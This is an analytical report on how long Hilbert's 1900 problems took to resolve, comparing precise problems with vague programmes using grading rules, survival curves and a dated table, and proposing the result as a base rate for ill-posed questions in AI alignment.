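# Hilbert's 1900 problems as evidence on how long precise and vague problems take to resolve

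## Hilbert's list and why it can serve as data

Hilbert's problems are a list of 23 open problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) published in 1900 as work for the coming century. They cover number theory, algebra, geometry, analysis and the foundations of mathematics. Some are exact yes-or-no questions, while others call for a whole theory and give no test for when it is finished. Because Hilbert published both kinds together, the list can be used to compare how long precise and vague problems take to resolve.

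### The lecture and its printings

Hilbert spoke in a minor slot at the Sorbonne in Paris on the morning of 8 August 1900, during the second International Congress of Mathematicians. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, recounts that Hilbert put off writing the text until May or June and so missed the printed programme. He ended up in a joint session of the sections on history and on teaching and, according to MacTutor's *1900 ICM*, had time for only ten of the 23 problems.

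The reception was modest too. Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the congress for American readers in *The International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris* (1900), described "a rather desultory discussion" afterwards. One speaker thought Hilbert had understated existing work on the equation of the seventh degree. Giuseppe Peano said that his Italian colleagues had already built the axioms for arithmetic that Hilbert wanted. It is slightly uncertain which ten problems Hilbert read out. Grattan-Guinness lists the twelfth and omits the seventh, but Scott mentions a question about transcendental numbers that belongs to the seventh.

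The full list appeared the same year in the proceedings of the Göttingen Academy of Sciences, and again in 1901 with three additions. Mary Winston Newson's English translation, Hilbert (1902), *Mathematical Problems*, appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. By then the congress organisers had decided that the paper was important enough to print alongside the plenary lectures. The printed list is more useful as data than the talk because its wording is on record, so later claims to have solved a problem can be checked against what Hilbert wrote.

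### What Hilbert asked of a good problem

Hilbert begins with a long introduction on what makes a problem good. He says it should be clear, and quotes an old French mathematician who held that a theory is complete only when its author can explain it to the first person he meets in the street. Hilbert demands such clarity even more of a problem. A good problem should also be difficult, yet "not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts".

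He is stricter about solutions, which must reach their result in a finite number of steps from a finite number of hypotheses that are implied in the statement of the problem and "always be exactly formulated". A proof that the thing sought is impossible also counts as a solution. In his view, for example, mathematicians had settled the problems of squaring the circle and solving equations of the fifth degree by radicals (with roots and ordinary arithmetic alone), though in a different sense than first intended. Any count of answered problems therefore has to treat refutations and proofs alike.

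Hilbert went further and declared his conviction that "every definite mathematical problem must necessarily be susceptible of an exact settlement". The word "definite" excludes problems that nobody has stated exactly, including some of his own. He came close to admitting this when he introduced the 23rd and last problem, a call to develop the calculus of variations. He said he had so far mostly kept to problems "as definite and special as possible" and would now close with a general one.

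Later readers have doubted that the other 22 are all precise problems. UC Davis' *Dissections of Polyhedra and Hilbert's third problem* describes most of the list as requests for general programmes. Grattan-Guinness thinks that Hilbert never considered carefully what a problem is, and distinguishes problems proper from research programmes and from examinations of foundations. He also finds that several numbered entries contain two or more problems, while a few may contain none. Hilbert's description of his list is therefore a poor guide to how precise the entries are, and anyone who wants to grade them has to read each one.

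### Two entries compared

The third problem concerns Euclid's theorem that two triangular pyramids with equal bases and equal heights have the same volume. The known proofs relied on the method of exhaustion, which approximates a solid by an unending series of simpler ones. Polygons can be compared without this method, because any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together into any other polygon of the same area. Gauss had regretted in letters that solid geometry lacked a proof of this kind. Hilbert suspected that none existed, and to show this he asked for two pyramids of equal base and height that cannot be cut into matching pieces, even after matching pieces are added to both. This is a *precise problem*, meaning a question that in 1900 had a yes-or-no answer and used only terms with agreed definitions. Hilbert's student Max Dehn soon proved that such pyramids exist,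 and a footnote in the 1902 text already reports his proof.

The sixth problem is to axiomatize "those physical sciences in which mathematics plays an important part", as geometers had axiomatized geometry. Hilbert puts probability and mechanics first. He then suggests deriving the motion of continuous matter from the motion of atoms, trying the reverse, starting from a few axioms and adding more to reach special theories, and checking each new axiom for consistency with the old ones. He does not say which sciences belong, how much of each the axioms must cover, or who decides when the work is done. Grattan-Guinness complains that most of the references concern mechanics although the title refers to physics, and that electromagnetism, a major research field at the time, is missing. The problem is a *programme*, meaning a request to develop a theory without stating a test for when it is complete.

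Scott wrote that in arithmetic and physics the mere formulation of the axioms is sometimes itself the problem. In the pyramid problem, mathematicians reason from given hypotheses, but in the sixth problem, on physics, they have to produce the hypotheses. The sixth problem therefore could not yet have a solution under Hilbert's own rule.

### Why a list fixed in advance is worth having

One way to estimate how long conjectures take to resolve is to collect well-known ones and look up their dates. Bergal did this for the research group AI Impacts in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, using conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and acknowledges that such a sample can be biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. A very recent solution keeps a conjecture in people's minds, and unusually hard conjectures may become famous because they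 are hard. In each case the outcome affects whether the conjecture gets into the sample. These effects bias the estimate in different directions, so it is hard to tell whether it is too long or too short.

Hilbert's list largely avoids this. He chose the entries in 1900, when he could not know how long each would take to resolve, and later events could not add or remove any. The one flaw is that Ludwik Antoni Birkenmajer had already solved the third problem in Kraków in 1882, though his solution came to light only recently. Waiting times are also measured from the same date for every entry. The precise and vague problems came from the same author and reached the same audience together, so a difference in their waiting times is harder to attribute to the period or to who was paying attention. The difference could still reflect difficulty, since the vague and precise problems may not have been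 equally hard in other respects.

The follow-up is also long, at 126 years by 2026, and the record is still changing. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that forms part of Hilbert's eighth problem. He found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and wrote it in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. The certification relies on software because the proof has roughly 17 million lines of code, too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

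Counting from 1900 leaves out the time a problem was open before Hilbert listed it. Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, for example, so it was already 41 years old by then. The list also excludes any question that was posed and answered before Hilbert wrote it.

### How to read waiting times

An invented example can introduce the few statistical ideas that the later analysis needs. Suppose somebody poses five problems on the same day. Mathematicians answer one after 10 years, one after 20 and one after 70. When we count after 100 years, two are still open.

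The average wait for the three answered problems is about 33 years, which is much too low as a summary because it leaves out the two slowest problems, still open after a century. Statisticians call those two *censored*, meaning that only a minimum waiting time is known, here 100 years. Entering their waits as exactly 100 years would wrongly treat them as answered on the day of the count.

A *survival curve* uses them properly. It shows the estimated share of problems still open after a given number of years. Here it starts at 100 per cent, drops to 80 after 10 years, to 60 after 20 and to 40 after 70, and then stays flat until the count. The data give no information beyond year 100.

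With a common starting date, drawing the curve is just counting. It gets harder when the clocks start at different times, as they do if one measures each wait from the year in which a vague problem first received an exact version. Say one of the two open problems became exact only 60 years in, so that it has been under observation for 40 years. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes each answer in turn and asks what fraction of the problems still under observation at that age survived it. At age 10, four out of five survive. At age 20, it is three out of four. At age 70 only two problems have been watched for long enough to count, and one of them survives. Multiplying the fractions gives the share still open:

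4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.3

The estimate after 70 years is now 30 per cent instead of 40, because the problem that started late no longer provides data at that age.

The *solving rate* is the chance per year that an open problem is answered. In the original example, the five problems were open for 10, 20, 70, 100 and 100 years, a total of 300 problem-years. Three were answered, so the rate is 1 per cent a year. If the rate r is constant, the share still open after t years is e^(−rt), and the *half-life*, the time in which half the problems are answered, is ln 2 divided by r, or about 69 years at 1 per cent. The formula predicts that 37 per cent will be open after a century, close to the 40 per cent in the example. Bergal fitted the same kind of curve to the Wikipedia conjectures and got a half-life of 117 years.

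A constant rate is an assumption, and the example gives some reason to doubt it. Two answers came in the first 20 years, over 90 problem-years, a rate of 2.2 per cent a year. Only one came in the remaining 80 years, over 210 problem-years, a rate of about 0.5 per cent. The easier problems may have been solved first, people may have lost interest, or the difference may be chance. Three answers are too few to tell. A standard 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent a year, which means a half-life between 24 and 340 years.

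The first limit on the data is its size. Hilbert's list has only 23 problems, and splitting them into precise and vague leaves each group small.

Another is that one man picked the problems, apparently in a hurry. Hilbert did not draw them at random, though he called them "merely samples of problems". He praised Fermat's last theorem and the three-body problem in his introduction but left both off the list. He gave little space to applied mathematics and a good deal to the calculus of variations, which had recently caught his interest. Grattan-Guinness cites Hilbert's former student Otto Blumenthal, who judged that few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research.

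The list was also famous, so even a partial solution brought its author prestige. Grattan-Guinness suspects that the list's glamour distorted what mathematicians worked on in the twentieth century. The extra effort probably made the waits shorter than for obscure problems of the same difficulty. Fame may also have encouraged ambitious authors to choose their own interpretation of a vaguer problem and then announce that they had solved it.

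These limits matter most when someone uses the numbers to estimate a new case. The past cases behind such an estimate are called a *reference class*. The five invented problems would be the reference class for a sixth, and the estimate would be only as good as their resemblance to it.

The new case here is an ill-posed question in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Nobody has yet stated such a question exactly enough for researchers to agree on what would count as an answer. One example is how to tell whether a system really has the goals its developers meant it to have. The question itself gives little evidence of when it will be answered, so someone who must decide whether to count on an answer by a certain date would want a base rate, meaning how often and how quickly comparable questions were answered in the past. According to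 Bergal, mathematical records are informative for this purpose to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI are similar to problems in mathematics.

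## Grading the problems and dating their answers

A grader first judges how precise each of Hilbert's problems was in 1900, and only then looks up when somebody answered it. The order matters because a problem with a famous solution tends to look as though it had been precise from the start.

Some entries need splitting before they can be graded or dated. The eighth problem contains three well-known conjectures: the Riemann hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone could prove any one of them and leave the others open, so each gets its own row. The eighteenth is split into questions about symmetry groups, space-filling solids and dense packings, and the sixth into probability and the rest of physics. These splits turn the 23 entries into 28 units.

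The count excludes the last part of the eighth problem, in which Hilbert asks for the results on primes to be extended to prime ideals, their counterparts in larger number systems. He does not say which results. Erich Hecke supplied the basic tools in 1917, but if the results include a version of the Riemann hypothesis for all these systems, this part is still unresolved. The sixteenth problem combines a question about the shapes of algebraic curves with one about the closed orbits of differential equations. It counts once because Hilbert presented it as a single inquiry and neither half has been answered.

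### Three questions about the 1900 wording

The grade depends on what Hilbert wrote and on what his readers knew in 1900. A grader asks:

1. Does the entry pose something that a yes or a no would answer?
2. Did every term in it have an agreed definition in 1900?
3. Would two experts of 1900, shown the same proposed solution, have agreed on whether it was one?

An entry that passes all three is a *precise problem*. An entry that contains a definite question, but with a key term or permitted method that was undefined or open to more than one reading, is a *partly defined problem*. An entry that fails the first question and offers no other test of success is a *programme*. Many entries are phrased as instructions ("find", "prove"), which is harmless when the instruction turns easily into a question. The third problem, for example, becomes the question of whether a certain pair of pyramids exists.

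The tenth problem shows why the year matters when grading a problem's precision. Hilbert considers polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as x² − 2y² = 1, which has the solution x = 3, y = 2. He asks for a process that determines "in a finite number of operations" whether any such equation has a whole-number solution. To a modern reader this is a precise question about algorithms, but nobody had defined an algorithm until Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did in 1936.

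The missing definition of a process mattered only if the answer was negative. The experts of 1900 would have recognized a working process if somebody had produced one. But a proof that no process exists makes a claim about every possible process, so it requires a definition of what a process is. The answer was negative, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. The tenth problem therefore belongs with the partly defined problems.

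Four other problems belong with it. In the second, on the consistency of arithmetic, Hilbert did not specify which methods of proof were allowed. He also left open what counts as a continuous group in the fifth, which class of functions one may use in the thirteenth, and which kind of differential equation would do in the twenty-first.

### Borderline cases

The first problem, the continuum hypothesis, is the most debatable of the precise ones. The question is whether any infinite set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Georg Cantor had defined "same size" by pairing off elements, so the terms were defined and the question had a yes-or-no form. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. Downgrading the problem for that reason would be a mistake, because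 it would rely on a discovery from 1963, just as it would be a mistake to upgrade the tenth problem because of a definition from 1936. A better argument for downgrading the first problem is that the word "set" was itself loose in 1900. Cantor already knew that some collections lead to contradictions, and Ernst Zermelo published the first axioms for sets only in 1908.

Goldbach's conjecture passes despite a slip in the wording. In the 1902 translation, "every integer" is the sum of two primes, which is false for 11. Any number theorist would have read this as every even integer, and the third question is there to allow for such slips.

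In the packing part of the eighteenth problem, Hilbert asks how to arrange "equal solids of given form" as densely as possible, and gives spheres and regular tetrahedra as examples. The question is a programme if it covers all solids, and the best packing of tetrahedra is still unknown. The row covers only spheres, because that question was old and exact, and it was the one mathematicians took up. This choice favours the precise group a little.

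The twentieth problem, by contrast, is vaguer than it sounds. Hilbert asks whether every regular problem in the calculus of variations has a solution, but he allows "certain assumptions" about the boundary and adds that the notion of a solution may be "suitably extended". Because the solver chooses both, almost any existence theorem could count as a yes. The eleventh, on quadratic forms whose coefficients are algebraic numbers, also contains a definite question about solving quadratic equations, but Hilbert offers it as one consequence of a theory he wants developed. In the ninth, he asks for the "most general" reciprocity law but gives no way to tell that a law is the most general one. All three are programmes, along with problems 4, 6, 12, 15, 16, 22 and 23.

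This grading is stricter than most. One commonly repeated tally sets aside only problems 4 and 23 as too vague ever to count as solved. Of the remaining "cleanly formulated" problems, it lists ten as having solutions that mathematicians agree on: 3, the probability part of 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19 and 21. Under the three questions above, four of those ten do not count as precise: 10, 11, 21 and the probability part of 6. Later mathematicians did much to make these four precise, and it is easy to credit Hilbert with their clarity. That would be a serious error in a study of waiting times, because if vague problems move into the precise group whenever someone solves them, the precise group will look quick to solve even if it was not.

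The historian Jeremy Gray, author of *The Hilbert Challenge* (2000), is also more generous. He regards most of the problems as solved, including some that Hilbert did not completely define, and considers the fourth too vague to judge. Grattan-Guinness's division into problems proper, research programmes and examinations of foundations is closer to the grades here, but they have no equivalent of his last category. Of the problems that probably belong in it, the consistency of arithmetic is graded as partly defined and the axioms of physics as a programme.

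### What counts as an answer

Specialists sometimes disagree about whether a problem is resolved, so each problem gets two dates. Under the *strict rule*, a problem counts as answered only if specialists broadly agree that it is resolved as Hilbert posed it. Under the *lenient rule*, it counts as answered once someone has resolved one accepted interpretation or the main case.

Hilbert's thirteenth problem asks whether the general equation of the seventh degree can be solved with functions of only two variables. Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold settled the question for continuous functions in 1957, which is the problem's date under lenient grading. Hilbert probably had algebraic functions in mind, and the question is still open for those, so the problem has no date under strict grading.

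The term "main case" has to be applied strictly, or every partial result would qualify. If Hilbert asks whether something always holds, a single counterexample answers the whole question, but a proof for a few small cases does not count. A special case counts toward the lenient date only if it covers most of what Hilbert described. The twelfth problem therefore has no date at all. Mathematicians solved it long ago for the number fields Hilbert thought easiest, but he considered the extension to every number field most important, and nobody has done that.

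### When to start and stop the clock

Several of the precise problems were old by 1900. Johannes Kepler stated the sphere-packing problem in 1611, and Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler about sums of primes in 1742. Alphonse de Polignac posed the twin prime conjecture in its present form in 1849, according to Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019). Counting from the original question instead of from 1900, sphere packing took 387 years to solve rather than 98, and the Riemann hypothesis has been open for 167 years rather than 126.

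Every problem is timed from 1900, although starting from the date it was first posed looks more faithful to the history. Hilbert could list only questions that were still open, so the sample includes Kepler's problem, which had gone unsolved for 289 years, but not similar questions that somebody answered in 1750. Adding the years before 1900 would therefore make mathematics look slower than it was. Also, nobody can say when a programme such as "develop the calculus of variations" was first posed.

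The end of the wait is harder to date. A proof's announcement, publication and acceptance by specialists can be decades apart. The most workable convention is to date a problem only if specialists have accepted its solution by the time of the count, and to use the year in which the complete argument became public. Using the date of acceptance would add the referees' working time to the wait, and in most cases nobody recorded when the last doubters accepted the proof.

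### The quicker answers

For most of the precise problems the convention makes no difference, because acceptance followed soon after the proof.

Dehn answered the third problem within months. In its modern form, his argument gives each solid a number that cutting cannot change. The number is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's length times f(θ), where θ is the angle between the two faces that meet there. The function f satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) and f(π) = 0. A cut along an edge splits its angle, and a cut across an edge splits its length. In both cases, the products for the parts add up to the original product. Where a cut creates a new edge, the angles around it add up to π or 2π, so the new edge contributes nothing. The pieces together therefore have the same total as the original solid, and adding matching pieces to two solids changes both totals equally.

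Consider two pyramids with the same base area and height. One is the corner of a cube, with three edges of length 1 that meet at right angles. The other has three edges of length 1 that form a chain, each at right angles to the other two. Six copies of the chain pyramid, half of them mirrored, fill a cube. Every angle of a cube is π/2, and f(π/2) = 0, so the totals for the cube and the chain pyramid are both zero. The corner pyramid's other three edges have length √2 and angle arccos(1/√3). This angle is not a rational multiple of π, so f can be chosen to be nonzero there. The two pyramids then have different totals, so neither can be cut into pieces that form the other.

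The seventh problem is about transcendental numbers, which solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Numbers that do solve such an equation are called algebraic. Hilbert asked whether a^b is always transcendental when a and b are algebraic, a is not 0 or 1, and b is irrational, as in 2^√2. Alexander Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved in 1934 that it is. Their proofs assume that a^b is algebraic and build a function out of exponentials that is zero at a great many points. Its next non-zero value then has to be smaller than an algebraic number of that kind can be, which is a contradiction. Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which Hilbert said he might live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, but that nobody in the room would live to see a proof for 2^√2. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproved 92 years after Gelfond and Schneider's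 proofs.

Hilbert's seventeenth problem asks whether every polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of fractions of polynomials. Hilbert knew that squares of polynomials are not always enough. Theodore Motzkin later gave a simple example, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which is never negative but is not a sum of squares of polynomials. Emil Artin proved in 1927 that fractions always suffice. He argued that if a never-negative polynomial f were not such a sum, one could order all the fractions consistently so that f counts as negative. He then showed that such an ordering forces f to take a negative value at some actual point, contradicting the assumption that f is never negative.

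The fourteenth problem took longer, and the answer was no. Hilbert wanted a proof that, among the polynomials in several variables that belong to a given field of fractions, finitely many always generate all the others through addition and multiplication. Oscar Zariski confirmed this for the smallest cases in 1954, but Masayoshi Nagata presented a counterexample in 32 variables in 1958. Shigeru Kuroda reduced the number of variables to three in 2005. Nagata's single counterexample had already answered the question, so the date is 1958 under both rules.

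Two parts of the eighteenth problem were also solved fairly quickly. Crystallographers knew that repeating patterns in ordinary space have only finitely many types of symmetry, and Hilbert asked whether the same holds in every dimension. Ludwig Bieberbach proved in 1910 that it does. Hilbert also asked for a solid whose copies can fill space, but never in an arrangement whose symmetries carry each copy to every other. Karl Reinhardt found one in 1928.

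### Sphere packing, 1998 or later

Kepler believed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. László Fejes Tóth showed in 1953 how one might reduce the question to a finite but enormous calculation. Wu-Yi Hsiang announced a proof in 1990 and published it in 1993, but other specialists found gaps that he did not close to their satisfaction. Publication is therefore not a sufficient test, because a table that relied on it would date the answer to 1993.

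Thomas Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. He reduced the problem to about 5,000 candidate configurations, and his programs ruled out every arrangement denser than Kepler's by solving roughly 100,000 optimization problems. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After several years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

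Hales was unhappy with 99 per cent, so in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite the whole argument in a form that proof-checking software could verify line by line. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, and the paper describing the formal proof came out in 2017.

The possible waits are therefore 98, 105, 114 or 117 years. The convention gives 98, since the complete argument was public in 1998 and later checks upheld it. The formal proof removed the remaining doubt but did not change the answer. But under the strict rule, someone counting in 2003 should have left the problem open. An answer can enter the record years after the date assigned to it, so the most recent part of any such table is provisional.

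The row for the Riemann hypothesis gives 2026 as the date of its answer. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence in the proof of 20 November, which several independent programs had checked. The strict rule requires agreement that the question is closed, and a proof can be certain before anyone finds it illuminating. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided about its million-dollar prize, and the Oxford number theorist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Clay requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains, so a grader who applied its terms would have to leave the problem open until late 2028 at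 the earliest.

### The nineteenth problem, 1904 or 1957

The nineteenth problem has two dates for a different reason. Nobody disputes the proofs, but the earlier one assumes more than the later one.

In the calculus of variations, one looks for a function that minimizes some total, such as the area of a surface. Hilbert noticed that the solutions are often *analytic*, meaning that near every point a power series reproduces them exactly. This held even when the boundary was rough. He asked whether the solutions of every *regular* problem are analytic. A problem is regular if the quantity to be minimized is itself analytic and satisfies a condition on its second derivatives.

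Sergei Bernstein answered yes in 1904 for functions of two variables, assuming that the solution has three continuous derivatives. Hilbert wrote the problem out in two variables, so this covers most of the original question. Over the next decades, mathematicians developed methods to prove that a minimizing function exists, but these methods guaranteed only first derivatives, and only in an averaged sense. Mathematicians could then prove that minimizers exist and that smooth enough solutions are analytic, but not that the minimizers were smooth enough. Charles Morrey proved this missing step for two variables in 1938, but it remained open for more variables.

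Ennio De Giorgi and John Nash closed it independently in 1957. If u is the minimizing function, one can differentiate the equation it satisfies. Each derivative v of u then solves an equation of the form

div(A(x)∇v) = 0

where the coefficients A(x) depend on the gradient of u. Since u may be rough, one knows only that these coefficients stay between two positive bounds. They may jump wildly from point to point. De Giorgi and Nash proved that v is nevertheless continuous, with a definite limit on how fast it can change (Hölder continuity). That makes the coefficients continuous in the same sense, and the older theory then yields one more derivative of u, which makes the coefficients smoother still. Repeating the step gives as many derivatives as Bernstein's argument and its extensions to more variables need.

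The strict date is 1957, the year specialists usually give for the solution, and the lenient date is 1904, so the waits are 57 years and 4 years. One could also defend 1938 by limiting the problem to the two variables Hilbert used. The problem still counts as precise, because in 1900 a solution of such an equation meant a function with enough derivatives for the equation to make sense. Mathematicians widened the question only later, when they began to allow rougher solutions.

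### Checking the open entries

Each row marked open needed checking against the announcements of autumn 2026, when a table like this, which until recently could go years without an update, could go out of date in a week. OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing open problems had been solved since September.

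Goldbach's conjecture is the most likely source of error, because headlines announced a breakthrough. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a proof by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The theorem states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes qualify, since each has exactly one prime factor, but so do 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). The theorem would follow from Goldbach's conjecture but does not imply it.

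ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) still listed the full conjecture as open in its edition of 6 October. This is weak evidence, since language models produced the ranking and only 148 of the 500 entries carry a dated note on their status. The absence of an accepted proof by December is better evidence.

The twin prime conjecture also remains open. The best result Quanta Magazine reported in 2019 was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246, and nobody has since lowered that bound to 2. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not directly help, because neither conjecture is known to follow from it. Among the broader problems, no announcement that autumn resolved the ninth, twelfth, sixteenth, twentieth or twenty-second.

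### The full table

A programme gets a lenient date only if an identifiable result settled an accepted reading of it or its main case. These results are Artin's reciprocity law (1927) for the ninth problem, Helmut Hasse's theory (1924) for the eleventh, Bartel van der Waerden's topological foundation (1930) for the fifteenth and the uniformization theorem (1907) for the twenty-second. The fourth has no lenient date because mathematicians have solved several versions of it, but none has become the accepted one. The twentieth has none because progress on it came in many steps, with no obvious last one.

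"Open" means that the problem has no answer under the given rule by December 2026. A plus sign marks a censored wait. Where the two rules give different waits, the wait under the strict rule comes first.

| No. | Problem in plain words | Grade | Strict date | Lenient date | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is any infinite set larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers? | Precise | Open | 1963 | 126+ / 63 |
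| 2 | Prove that the axioms of arithmetic never contradict one another | Partly defined | Open | 1931 | 126+ / 31 |
| 3 | Are there two pyramids of equal base and height that cannot be cut into matching pieces? | Precise | 1900 | 1900 | 0 |
| 4 | Study the geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path | Programme | Open | Open | 126+ |
| 5 | Is every continuous group automatically a smooth one? | Partly defined | Open | 1952 | 126+ / 52 |
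| 6, probability | Find axioms for probability | Programme | 1933 | 1933 | 33 |
| 6, physics | Find axioms for mechanics and other physics, and derive the motion of fluids from that of atoms | Programme | Open | Open | 126+ |
| 7 | Is a^b transcendental when a is algebraic (not 0 or 1) and b is algebraic and irrational? | Precise | 1934 | 1934 | 34 |
| 8, Riemann | Do all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2? | Precise | 2026 | 2026 | 126 |
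| 8, Goldbach | Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? | Precise | Open | Open | 126+ |
| 8, twin primes | Do infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2? | Precise | Open | Open | 126+ |
| 9 | Find the most general reciprocity law for number fields | Programme | Open | 1927 | 126+ / 27 |
| 10 | Find a process that decides whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions | Partly defined | 1970 | 1970 | 70 |
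| 11 | Develop the theory of quadratic forms with algebraic coefficients | Programme | Open | 1924 | 126+ / 24 |
| 12 | Extend Kronecker's theorem on abelian fields to every number field | Programme | Open | Open | 126+ |
| 13 | Can functions of two variables solve the general equation of the seventh degree? | Partly defined | Open | 1957 | 126+ / 57 |
| 14 | Do finitely many polynomials always generate certain systems of polynomials? | Precise | 1958 | 1958 | 58 |
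| 15 | Put Schubert's methods of counting geometric figures on a rigorous footing | Programme | Open | 1930 | 126+ / 30 |
| 16 | Describe the arrangement of the ovals of algebraic curves and of the closed orbits of differential equations | Programme | Open | Open | 126+ |
| 17 | Is every polynomial that is never negative a sum of squares of fractions? | Precise | 1927 | 1927 | 27 |
| 18, groups | Are there finitely many types of crystal symmetry in each dimension? | Precise | 1910 | 1910 | 10 |
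| 18, tiling | Can a solid fill space, but never with all its copies equivalent by symmetry? | Precise | 1928 | 1928 | 28 |
| 18, spheres | What is the densest packing of equal spheres? | Precise | 1998 | 1998 | 98 |
| 19 | Are solutions of regular variational problems always analytic? | Precise | 1957 | 1904 | 57 / 4 |
| 20 | Show that regular variational problems have solutions under suitable boundary conditions | Programme | Open | Open | 126+ |
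| 21 | Is there a Fuchsian differential equation for every prescribed set of singular points and monodromy group? | Partly defined | 1989 | 1908 | 89 / 8 |
| 22 | Express analytic relations through automorphic functions | Programme | Open | 1907 | 126+ / 7 |
| 23 | Develop the calculus of variations further | Programme | Open | Open | 126+ |

A careful grader could change several of these entries. The eleventh problem's strict entry is open because Hilbert also wanted solutions in the whole numbers of each field, which Hasse's theory does not settle. The common tally treats Hasse's work as a full solution, which would make the strict date 1924. The lenient date for the second problem is that of Gödel's negative result, but a grader who prefers Gerhard Gentzen's positive result would enter 1936. The fifth problem's strict entry is open because Hilbert wrote about groups of transformations,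 and one version of that question, the Hilbert–Smith conjecture, is still unproven. Specialists who accept the narrower reading, about groups considered on their own, would enter 1952 in both columns.

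## What the waiting times show

Under the strict rule, mathematicians have answered 9 of the 12 precise problems, 2 of the 5 partly defined ones and 1 of the 11 programmes. Under the lenient rule, the counts are 10, 5 and 5. The share answered is higher for the precise problems than for the programmes under both rules, but the gap is much smaller under the lenient rule, where it could be due to chance. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations from the dates in the table above.

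Averaging the waits of the answered problems misleadingly makes programmes look quicker than precise problems, only because it leaves out the programmes that are still open. Under the strict rule, the nine answered precise problems took 49 years on average, while the one answered programme, the axioms of probability, took 33. Under the lenient rule, the averages are 45 years for precise problems and 24 for programmes.

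### The precise problems

The strict waits are 0, 10, 27, 28, 34, 57, 58, 98 and 126 years. The other three problems, the continuum hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture, are censored at 126 years. Each answer lowers the curve by one twelfth.

Dehn solved one of the problems in 1900, leaving 92 per cent open. By 1934, Bieberbach, Artin, Reinhardt, and Gelfond and Schneider had reduced the open share to 58 per cent. De Giorgi and Nash reduced it to 50 per cent in 1957, so the median wait is 57 years. The share fell to 42 per cent a year later with Nagata's counterexample, to 33 per cent in 1998 with Hales's proof, and to 25 per cent in 2026 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

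The lenient rule changes two of the twelve waits. It counts the continuum hypothesis as answered after 63 years and shortens the wait for the nineteenth problem from 57 years to 4. The median drops to 34 years. The curve reaches 50 per cent in 1934 and stays there until 1958, so any figure between 34 and 58 would describe the middle of this group about equally well. With only twelve problems, changing one date can move the median by decades.

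The constant solving rate follows from the same waits. Under the strict rule the nine answered problems were open for 438 years between them and the three open ones for 3 × 126 = 378, which makes 816 problem-years:

9 / 816 ≈ 1.1 per cent a year

half-life = ln 2 × 816 / 9 ≈ 63 years

Under the lenient rule there are ten answers in 700 problem-years, a rate of 1.4 per cent a year and a half-life of 49 years. The half-life is uncertain under both rules, with a 95 per cent interval of about 33 to 137 years under the strict rule and about 26 to 101 under the lenient one. The choice of rule matters less here than the small number of problems, because the two intervals overlap so much.

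A constant rate fits the precise group surprisingly well. With the strict rate, the formula predicts 34 per cent of the problems still open after 98 years and 25 per cent after 126, and the actual shares are 33 and 25 per cent. The rate may have slowed, since seven answers came in the first 60 years (514 problem-years, or 1.4 per cent a year) and two in the remaining 66 (302 problem-years, or 0.7 per cent a year). But two answers are too few to establish a slowdown, and the single answer from 2026 is not enough to show that AI has reversed one.

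### How much depends on the Riemann hypothesis

The ninth strict answer is only weeks old, and a grader who applied the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules would not count it yet.

There may also be a second proof. On the day Alpöge released his, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, uploaded a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, apparently a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, who worked without AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many number theorists are reserving judgement because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. If specialists accept this proof, the date in the table will still be 2026.

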